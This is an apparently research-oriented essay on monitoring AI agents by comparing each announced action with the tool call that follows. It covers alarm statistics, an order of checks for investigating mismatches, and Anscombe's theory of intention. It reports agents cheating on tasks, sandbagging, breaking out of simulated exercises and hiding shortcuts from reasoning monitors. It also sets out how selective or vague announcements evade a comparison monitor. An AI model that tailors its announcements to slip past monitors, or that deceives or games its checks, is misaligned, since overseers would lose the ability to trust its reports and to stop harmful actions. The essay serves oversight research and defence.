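The 30 percent is the least certain number in the illustration. When agents in Bobadilla and colleagues' study cheated on programming tasks, the command types they declared conflicted with the observed effects in only 3 of 49 runs, or about 6 percent. That figure counts runs rather than steps, but a 6 percent rate for steps would cut the chance of harm after an alarm to 0.06 percent. An agent that tailors its announcements to the monitor could lower the rate further. If harmful steps matched their announcements more reliably than benign ones, an alarm would be evidence that the step was benign.

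A 0.3 percent chance may still justify a check. If a check takes one minute and always prevents the harm, it is worth making when the harm would waste more than about 334 minutes of work, or five and a half hours. With the free-text parser, the harm would have to waste 8,000 minutes, or more than three working weeks.

### Several mismatches in one run

Two or three mismatches in a row are much stronger evidence of harm than one. Suppose a harmful run has a mismatch on 30 percent of its steps and a benign run on 1 percent, with each step independent of the others. Each mismatch then multiplies the odds that the run is harmful by 30. If 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, the chance of harm is 0.3 percent after one mismatch, 8 percent after two in a row and 73 percent after three.

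An overseer must also count the steps that matched. A benign agent that mismatches on 1 percent of steps will average two mismatches in a 200-step task and has an 87 percent chance of at least one, so three scattered mismatches would not be unusual. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines a monitor's false-alarm risk as the probability that it fires at any point during a safe sequence.

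The larger problem is that mismatches often share a cause. Suppose half of the benign ones come from a software fault that is present in 0.5 percent of runs and garbles every call in them, while the rest occur independently on 0.5 percent of steps. One mismatch still raises the odds of harm about thirtyfold. After that, another follows on the next step in about half of benign runs but only 31 percent of harmful ones, because many of the benign runs that have had one mismatch have the fault. The second mismatch should therefore make the overseer less suspicious. After three in a row, the chance of harm is about 0.06 percent, compared with the 73 percent we get by multiplying the odds as if the mismatches were independent.

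Real faults cluster like this. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's Bash tool on Windows changed 67 percent of the calls that contained a pair of backslashes, so a project whose commands contain such pairs could set off the alarm repeatedly.

Harmful mismatches can cluster too, since an agent that hides one deletion will probably hide the next. If 30 percent of harmful runs had a mismatch on every step and the other harmful runs had none, three mismatches in a row would raise the chance of harm to about 0.6 percent. The overseer therefore has to estimate how likely each new mismatch was, *given the earlier ones*, in a harmful run and in a benign one. A mismatch with a different tool on a different machine adds much more evidence of harm than another garbled path.

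### What each reading advises

The two readings of announcements start to matter only when the overseer decides what to do about the delete command.

If the overseer reads the agent's stated plan as an intention, she asks the agent "Why?" in Anscombe's sense, as a request for its reasons. If the deletion was a slip, the plan to list the files still stands, so she restores the folder and has the agent list them. If the agent had a good reason to change its plan, she may accept the deletion and object only that the agent didn't tell her first.

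If the overseer reads the agent's announcement as a prediction, the announcement sets no standard for the action, so she has no plan to restore. She records that the prediction was wrong and judges the deletion separately, mainly by whether the user's request allowed it. If the request did allow it, she doesn't need to undo the deletion.

| | Intention reading | Prediction reading |
|---|---|---|
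| What needs correcting | The action, unless the agent had good reason to change its plan | The forecast, and also the action if it was wrong in itself |
| Blame for the mismatch | Depends on whether the agent lied, slipped, changed its mind or met interference | None |
| Trust in later announcements | Much lower after a lie, hardly changed after interference | Slightly lower, in line with the agent's record |
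| Aim of retraining | Actions that carry out the announcements | Announcements that forecast the actions |
| An irreversible call that has not yet run | Pause it | Pause it |

A pause makes sense on either reading. If the agent meant to list the files, the pause may prevent a mistake. If the announcement was only a forecast, the forecast the developer was relying on has failed just before an action she can't undo. A pause also protects her from accidents, which the 0.3 percent figure leaves out, because an accidental command deletes her files just as a malicious one does. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes a similar system that estimates the risk of a tool call before it runs, then allows it, sends it for review or blocks it. A mismatch could move a call up one level on that scale. For a call that only reads files, logging the mismatch is probably enough.

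The two readings differ most in how a mismatch affects trust. An overseer who treats announcements as intentions and discovers a lie has reason to doubt all the agent's other announcements, including those that matched its actions. If she treats them as forecasts, she adds one failure to a record. If 20 of the last 1,000 announced listings ended in deletions, one more raises the rate from 2.0 to 2.1 percent. Relying on that overall rate is too lenient if the failures are concentrated on destructive actions, so she should keep a separate record for those. She could then spot an agent that regularly announced listings before deletions without having to decide whether it lied.

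If an agent says it will list files but deletes them, a developer can also retrain either its actions or its words to remove the mismatch. By training the actions to fit the words, she hopes to get an agent that lists the files as it said it would. Training the words to fit the actions may instead produce an agent that still deletes the files but accurately says so beforehand. A reward for matching alone doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, so the developer also needs to reward the right action.

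### An order of checks for the build folder

After pausing the call, or restoring the files if the call has already run, the overseer can look for the cause. She should start with the checks that take little effort and clear up the most alarms, and leave any accusation of lying until last because it needs the most evidence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post about investigating models' misconduct, recommends saving the message history and a snapshot of the file system, because most later tests involve rerunning the incident.

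The overseer first checks whether the monitor parsed the announcement correctly. A careless parser could extract "list" from "I won't list these again, I'll just delete them". She can check this in seconds by rereading the sentence. When Wang read decisions from a dedicated line instead of free text, one model's mismatch rate fell by a factor of twelve, which suggests that this check alone could clear about eleven of every twelve alarms from a free-text parser.

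Next she checks whether something altered the call on its way to execution, using a record of what the agent emitted and what each program along the path received. If the agent emitted a list command and the files disappeared, it did what it said, and the fault lies in the path or in a script such as "show_build". An error message isn't enough to locate the fault. In the working sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, 426 calls failed with a Bash or Python parse error. The path had caused 306 of these failures, but the agent received each of them as an error in its own text.

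If the emitted text was valid, replaying the call to a stand-in program, as Yang and colleagues did, can show whether the path caused the mismatch. An overseer shouldn't rely on comparing the sent and received strings alone, because that comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of 35 unchanged pairs. With their full method, Yang and colleagues correctly attributed to the path 54 of the 56 failures it had caused, and wrongly attributed to it 1 of 46 others.

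If the agent really did emit the delete command, the overseer checks what new information entered the model's input between the announcement and the call, including tool results, user messages and reminders from the harness. If the announcement and the call came in the same message, nothing entered between them and she can skip this step. Otherwise, she reruns the agent's step without the new information. If the agent now lists the files as it announced, the new information probably caused the change.

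The information may have been false, or the agent may have misread it. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) gave agents faulty tool results. One kind of inconsistent result often switched the agent's most likely next action to one that would change something, but comparing likelihoods did not clearly reveal the fault. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studied agents in which one component sets subgoals and another carries them out. In about half of the task settings with failures, most failures involved the two components interpreting the situation differently, and no departure from the subgoal was detected. The overseer should therefore find out both what the folder contained and what the agent thought it contained.

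If no new information explains the deletion, the agent may have changed its mind without announcing it. The most direct evidence is any reasoning between the announcement and the call, such as a remark that the build program can recreate the files. The overseer can also rerun the step many times from just after the announcement. If the agent deletes the files in 2 of 100 reruns, the original deletion was probably a slip or an unlikely sample. If it deletes them in 80, something in the record makes deletion likely, and a change of mind or an insincere announcement becomes a more likely explanation. The agent's next actions are also evidence, since an agent that had slipped might try to restore the files.

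Reruns have limits. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that an agent may have used live outside services, which a rerun can't reproduce. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied web agents that try to use page elements that don't exist, and found that clean comparisons between runs are rarely possible. When the researchers removed the valid action an agent had chosen, the run took a different course within one step. Reruns from the same point also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because they share the same history.

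### When to conclude that the agent lied

The overseer should consider insincerity only after these checks. Ruling out the other causes doesn't prove that the agent lied, since she may have missed one. She needs evidence that the agent had already decided on deletion when it announced a listing, and that it announced the listing in order to mislead.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates why it is hard to tell deception from a learned habit with the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have a plan to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. One test is whether it still whines when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, it has probably learned a habit.

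The overseer can run a similar test on saved copies of the folder. In some reruns, she tells the agent in the prompt that a developer reads each announcement and will stop any deletion. In others, she tells it that nobody reads them. If the agent announces a listing mainly when someone could stop the deletion, and announces the deletion when nobody could, its announcement depends on the reader's likely response. That would be evidence of insincerity, though she should vary the wording in case the agent is reacting to a particular phrase.

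Past investigations of this kind give good reason for caution. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. Aditya and Gerson investigated one such case, in which the model DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove its abilities instead of deploying it. The model was mostly confused about what the user wanted, though its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When Aditya and Gerson made clear that nobody was asking it to underperform, the rate of deliberate underperformance fell from 60.5 to 4.2 percent.

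Their first attempt at this, adding one sentence about wanting an accurate picture of the model's abilities, would have misled them. The rate was still 34.9 percent, because the model noticed the sentence and reasoned its way around it. An overseer who changes the prompt has to check that the model understood the change as intended. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that weak causal tests lead researchers to read too much into behaviour that looks deceptive. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to establish a model's motives, calls for several independent experiments that point to the same conclusion.

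It is worth finding out whether a mismatch came from confusion or deception, because the remedy depends on the cause. If a confused agent deletes files, a simple rule that holds destructive commands for approval may be enough. An agent that means to deceive would look for a way around the rule. A capable one would also prefer to act when an innocent explanation is available, so the overseer should keep a record even of the alarms that her early checks clear. If an agent repeatedly makes ambiguous announcements just before deleting files, she should look again.

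Few overseers could do all this for every alarm. In the illustration, a million steps produce about 10,000 alarms, so the early checks must be automatic. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4 to 57.9 percent of the alarms from mainstream monitors were raised on safe runs, even on test data, where unsafe runs are usually much more common than in ordinary work. It warns that repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond to later alarms.

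### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the agent why it deleted the files would be much quicker, but its answer may be weak evidence. Asking fits Anscombe's use of the question "Why?", because on her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who act intentionally know the answer. But an agent could reply, "Sorry, I meant to list them," whether it slipped, changed its mind or lied. If an agent that slipped would say this 90 percent of the time and one that lied would say it 80 percent of the time, the reply has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favour of a slip.

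In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to be simulated. Anthropic first reported that the models appeared to have believed they were in a simulation, because their reasoning regularly described the exercises that way. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

For that assessment, researchers stopped the record of one incident at various points and asked the model, Claude Mythos 5, whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time. If two answers contradict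 each other, at least one must be a false report of what the model believed.

Aditya and Gerson found a similar conflict in Kimi K2 Thinking, which was supposed to find a secret number by guessing but sometimes read it from a file. When they asked the model immediately afterwards whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When they instead asked it as an outside observer, showing it a record of the run or a description of the task, it never said yes.

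Explanations are still a good source of hypotheses. Anthropic says it trusts a model's reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. When Aditya and Gerson asked another model, Kimi K2.5, to rank its motives for exposing a company's misconduct, it usually put human rights first, which matched their experimental results. But in the justifications it wrote while working, it mentioned protecting investors more often.

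The overseer can test an explanation by changing the fact it relies on. Anthropic did this by adding evidence that the systems Claude Mythos 5 was attacking were real. At one point in the record, the share of reruns in which the model said they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise roughly 45 percent of the time, about as often as before. Its stated belief therefore explained little of its behavior, although it did mostly stop when told unambiguously that the systems were real. If the build-folder agent says it deleted the files because the build program could recreate them, the overseer can add a file that the program can't recreate, make sure the agent knows this, and run the step again. If the agent still deletes everything, its stated reason was probably not the real one.

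## Can agents fit their announcements to the monitor?

An overseer's estimate of how often harmful steps produce a mismatch holds only while agents keep announcing their steps in the same way. An agent might instead write a *tailored announcement*, shaped by how the monitor will judge it. A comparison monitor makes lying risky, but it is much less effective against a true announcement that omits the harmful part of a step.

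### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps drinking water into a house's tank. Someone has poisoned the water, and the people in the house will die when they drink it. In a single action, the man is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, refilling the water supply and poisoning the household. If a neighbour asks what he is doing, he can truthfully say that he is refilling the water supply. A comparison monitor would check that water had reached the tank and find nothing wrong.

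How the action looks depends on which description the speaker picks. A listener who hears only about the water will think the man helpful, but will think him a murderer after hearing about the poison. Philosophy Talk's *Philosopher of Action* includes the further detail that the people in the house are Nazis, which may change the listener's mind again.

Anscombe ordered the descriptions by repeatedly asking "Why?" The man moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to refill the supply, and refills the supply to poison the household. Anscombe's summary is that each description gives an intention behind the action described just before it. A person who announces the action can stop at any of these descriptions.

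An AI agent can describe the same action in several accurate ways. Suppose the build folder contains the only copy of a report that the developer wrote by hand. An agent that deletes the folder is running a command, clearing the folder, freeing disk space and destroying the report. It writes "I will clear the build folder to free up disk space" and then deletes it. The announced operation and object both match the call, so the monitor raises no alert and the developer loses her report.

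The agent may not have known about the report. University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* gives the example of a man who knows he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank. Holding someone responsible for an action under some description requires asking whether he knew, or should have known, that the description was true. The agent was careless if it never looked inside the folder, but if it had read the report and mentioned only the disk space, it was hiding something, or at least didn't care.

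Effects that someone foresees but doesn't care about are difficult to classify. Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison but says that it was no concern of his and he was only doing his job. By Anscombe's test, that answer to "Why?" does not make the poisoning intentional. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as intentional, although the man neither intended nor wanted it. On both accounts, someone can knowingly bring about an effect he does not intend. An agent that only wants the disk space, and foresees that the report will be lost too, can therefore state its whole intention without mentioning the report. The developer would have to ask about foreseen effects separately.

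A speaker also can't make something his intention just by saying that it is. Anscombe raised this possibility and rejected it. If the agent chose this folder to get rid of the report, writing "I am only freeing up space" doesn't change why it chose the folder.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram compares a narrow action inside a wider one to matryoshka dolls. Later events, or other actions that complete it, may determine what the wider action is. A monitor that compares one announcement with one call checks only the narrowest action. Suppose an agent moves the report into the build folder while sorting documents, and clears the folder ten steps later. Both announcements are true, but together the two steps destroy the report, which neither would do alone.

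### Three routes to a clean record

Suppose that the agent is going to delete the folder with the report in it. Three different announcements might keep the developer from worrying.

| Announcement | Example | What the monitor finds | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "I will list the files in the build folder" | A mismatch, provided it can see what the call does | An agent that expects the monitor to miss the difference |
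| True but selective | "I will clear the build folder to free up disk space" | A match | An agent that knows what the developer would object to, or training that favours reassuring descriptions |
| Too vague to fail | "I will carry on tidying the project" | A match, almost whatever the agent does | Training that penalises mismatches |

A false announcement is the least promising of these, because it goes undetected only where the monitor can't observe the action properly. To rely on it, an agent would need some idea of what the monitor checks. Training to avoid mismatches would also discourage false announcements, since each one the monitor caught would lower the agent's reward.

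The same training favours vague announcements, even if the agent doesn't know that a monitor exists. Suppose a developer takes one point off an agent's reward for every mismatch. If specific announcements don't match the action on 2 percent of steps and vague ones always do, a vague announcement earns 0.02 points more on average. This small advantage can add up over many thousands of attempts in reinforcement learning. The agent would learn to be vague almost entirely from harmless steps. The developer would see the mismatch rate fall and might conclude that the agent had become more reliable.

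An agent could come to announce its actions selectively in two ways. If reviewers give lower marks to announcements that mention deletion, it may learn to write "clear" or "tidy" instead of "delete". It could also work out for itself what the developer would object to and leave that out. An obvious test is whether the omissions depend on who is reading. A learned habit should show up regardless of the reader, while an agent with a model of its monitor could be candid when nobody is checking.

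Two cases from Anthropic make this test harder to interpret. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), the company noticed in February 2026 that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing comments to a "reviewer" even in tasks that had none. So an agent can write for an audience without first finding out whether it has one.

The other case shows a habit that does depend on the audience. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes a study in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly flawed tasks. It learned to cheat on graded work. Elsewhere, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, in which case it misbehaved there too. So if an agent's announcements change when the overseer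 mentions a reader, the agent may have planned the change, or it may have learned to respond to signs of a grader. The overseer would need other evidence, such as the agent's reasoning, to tell which.

To tailor its announcements deliberately, a model must at least be able to consider whether someone is watching, and current models can. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a study in which OpenAI checked how often six models remarked that they might be in a test. Such remarks appeared in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of its coding agent. However, a model can suspect a test without knowing which two pieces of text a monitor compares.

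### Insincere speakers and forecasters who aim to please

If announcements express intentions, the false announcement is insincere. The selective one is sincere in what it states, because the agent has decided to clear the folder and says so. But it lacks candour, which matters because the developer reads announcements to find out about anything she might want to stop.

It is harder to say what is wrong with a vague announcement. People's plans are usually partial, so an agent starting a task may have decided only to tidy the project. But just before a call, an agent with intentions has presumably chosen a particular command. If it then announces only "I will carry on tidying", it is withholding a decision it has already made.

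On the prediction reading, the agent has no decision to withhold. But Speaks notes that "prediction" can mean either a statement about the future or an unspoken belief about it, and training can make the two differ. A weather forecaster whose pay depends on how much listeners like her forecasts will learn to say "sunny" more often than she expects sun, though her expectations may stay the same. Similarly, training on a monitor's verdicts could change what an agent announces without changing whatever determines its next call. Some of this bias may be present before any such training, since models predict more flattering behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

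If the developer instead rewarded announcements for leaving the overseer less surprised by the agent's actions, the agent would do best by reporting its real estimates, and vagueness would gain it nothing. With the overseer's earlier probabilities for the build-folder agent, her average surprise without an announcement is 1.76 bits. If the agent writes "I will carry on tidying the project", her probabilities don't change, so the average is still 1.76 bits. But announcing a listing reduced her surprise by 0.56 bits on the steps where the agent went on to do one.

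An overseer could track this saving over time. If mismatches become rarer while the saving shrinks towards zero, the announcements are getting vaguer, not more accurate. But the measure would miss the selective announcement, which predicts the delete command very well but doesn't let her foresee the loss of the report.

### What training pressure does to a model's words

The best evidence that training can make a model's record look cleaner without improving its behaviour comes from models' private reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. By the end of the run, the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention had risen from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

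*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and no production model came out of it. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common, while shortcut-related words in the reasoning became 61 percent less common. Anyone judging the model by its vocabulary would therefore have concluded that it had improved greatly, when its behaviour had become worse.

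If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Of those 126, the model would have taken about 46 silently, up from about 11, and mentioned about 80, down from about 89. So the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but all of the increase was in silent ones. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the mentions stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though two small runs are not enough to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere.

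OpenAI had reported a similar result in March 2025. When it penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, the model kept cheating but wrote about it less.

Rewarding good statements can go wrong too. According to Xataka, Anthropic had added a reward meant to encourage honesty, and Mythos Preview learned to pile up warnings and qualifications because they raised its score. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training task. Xataka points out that training favours whatever scores well, so this can happen without any wish to deceive. No action can contradict an announcement with enough qualifications ("I may list, move or remove some files as needed"), so this case is probably the closest known parallel to announcements too vague to fail a monitor's comparison.

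Current models vary a good deal in how readily they exploit a check. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan that measures how often agents cheat instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1 percent, while models from several other developers had rates in double figures. The lower rates are encouraging, but they describe finished models and don't show what would happen if a developer began to train one of them against a comparison monitor.

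### How far this carries over to announcements

None of these experiments trained a model on mismatches between announcements and tool calls, so the results apply only by analogy. The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect. Google penalized what the model wrote about its shortcuts, so the model could avoid the penalty by writing less. A penalty for mismatches also depends on the action, so some of the training pressure will push the agent to do what it announced, which is what the developer wants.

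In other respects announcements look more vulnerable than reasoning. A model uses its reasoning to work out what to do, so it can't freely rewrite that reasoning. According to Zvi's summary of Google's tests in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model can often hide something from a monitor that reads its reasoning, but it does worse on hard tasks when it does so. An announcement is only a sentence or two, written after most of the work is done. Changing "delete" to "clear" is unlikely to make the agent worse at managing files.

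Developers also try to avoid training agents' private reasoning, but they already train agents to write progress updates for users. A user who prefers a calm, confident update to an alarming one puts a little of the same pressure on agents that Google applied by accident.

Omissions are also harder to recognise in an announcement than in reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether reasoning reveals what influenced an answer. Exame reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Zaman and Srivastava later objected that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them by name. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures. Both sides agreed that the reasoning should reflect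 the hint somehow, but an announcement has to name only the next step, so an agent can leave out its reasons, or the report in the folder, and still write a normal announcement.

Training against a comparison monitor would probably produce fewer false announcements and more vague or selective ones, though nobody has measured the size of either effect.

### When an alarm lowers suspicion

In the earlier illustration, 1 step in 10,000 was harmful, harmful steps had a mismatch 30 percent of the time and benign ones 1 percent, and an alarm multiplied the odds of harm by 30. Now suppose that agents tailor their announcements on harmful steps, and that these steps have a mismatch only 0.5 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio becomes:

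*0.5% / 1% = 0.5*

An alarm now halves the probability that a step is harmful, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. In a million steps, the 100 harmful ones produce half an alarm on average and the benign ones produce 9,999. If the overseer investigated every alarm, she would find an average of one harmful step in every two million steps taken, about half as many as if she checked the same number of steps at random.

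She can't simply reverse the rule and investigate the steps that match, because they make up 99 percent of the work and a match raises the chance of harm by only half a percent in relative terms.

Concealment alone would not push the mismatch rate on harmful steps this low. Software can garble a path or drop a backslash whatever the agent's purpose, so an agent that merely avoided lying would still have a mismatch on about 1 percent of its harmful steps. To get below that, its announcements would have to be less open to innocent error than ordinary ones, which they would be if they were vague. If half of the benign mismatches come from small errors in the announcement and half from changes to the call on its way to the program, a sufficiently vague announcement would remove the first half and leave a rate of 0.5 percent.

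Nearly all harmful steps would also have to be tailored. Let *t* be the share that are, and suppose the rest still have a mismatch 30 percent of the time:

*mismatch rate on harmful steps = 30% × (1 − t) + 0.5% × t*

This rate drops below 1 percent only when *t* is above about 98 percent. If half the harmful steps are tailored, the rate is about 15 percent, and an alarm still multiplies the odds of harm by 15. If untailored harmful steps mismatch only 6 percent of the time, as the runs in which agents cheated on programming tasks suggest, the rate drops below 1 percent once *t* is above about 91 percent.

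So tailoring will usually weaken an alarm long before it reverses its meaning. But the harmful steps that still set off alarms would come from careless agents and clumsy attackers, while those that didn't would come from agents good enough to tailor their announcements. An overseer who calculates the likelihood ratio from the cases she has caught will overestimate it, because she is least likely to have caught the tailored ones.

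### What developers and overseers can do

The easiest precaution is to keep mismatches out of the training reward. Zvi quotes a similar policy that Google has for its own monitors. Google uses what the monitors find to repair flawed training tasks, but avoids training against them or using their outputs as a training signal. A developer who takes this precaution gives up an easy way to make announcements more accurate. If she wants that accuracy, she could score each announcement by how surprising the call is given what was announced. This is safer than penalising mismatches because it gives vagueness no advantage, but it still rewards a selective announcement that predicts the call.

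This rule is harder to follow than to adopt. Google's penalty affected the reasoning by accident. Xataka reports that when Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in spring 2026, more than 10 percent had some problem, and human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about real problems as false alarms. Developers can also apply pressure indirectly. If a developer trains eight versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest mismatches, she has selected for few mismatches without rewarding that in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Vagueness in announcements would be a natural trait to study with it.

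A harness can deal with vagueness by refusing to run a call until the announcement names an operation and an object. "I will carry on tidying the project" would be rejected. More specific announcements give the agent more ways to make honest mistakes, but this may be worth it. Suppose, for illustration, that the mismatch rate doubled to 2 percent on benign steps and rose from 0.5 to 10 percent on harmful ones. The likelihood ratio would then rise from 0.5 to 5.

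Selective announcements need a further step, because they can be specific. The harness can ask the agent questions that matter to the developer, such as whether the call will destroy anything that nobody can recreate. An agent that has read the report must then either admit that the call will destroy it or write something false. An agent that hasn't read it can say so, and the harness can make it do so before it deletes anything. No list of questions will cover every true description of an action, but a short list can cover irreversible effects.

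The overseer should also judge the action without relying on the agent's words. Exame describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. It missed 19 percent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the agent's full reasoning. The cause and the number of records are unknown, and two models from the same family may share blind spots. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. It is therefore sensible to have one judge review only the actions and another review both the actions and the words. If the second judge can add alarms but not cancel them, the two together will miss no more violations than the first would alone, though they will raise some extra false alarms.

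With these checks in place, the comparison becomes more useful. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, helps to show why. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they *intend* to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make them ill for a day. They would get the money before the afternoon and wouldn't have to drink the toxin. But they can foresee having no reason to drink it, which makes it hard to intend to. If the billionaire paid for the words "I will drink it", anyone could collect, whereas if he paid only after watching the person drink, the words would have to be true. A comparison monitor is like the billionaire who waits to see the person drink. It can't detect an intention, but an agent that announces a harmless step must either take that step or set off the alarm.

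Suppose an agent intends to delete the source code. The comparison monitor catches the deletion if the agent announced that it would list files, and a check against the user's request catches it if the agent announced the deletion. The harness rejects vaguer announcements. These checks can still miss harm that nobody thought to ask about, such as the loss of a handwritten report from a folder that was supposed to hold only generated files. A copy of the folder will protect the developer from that kind of loss better than any announcement could.
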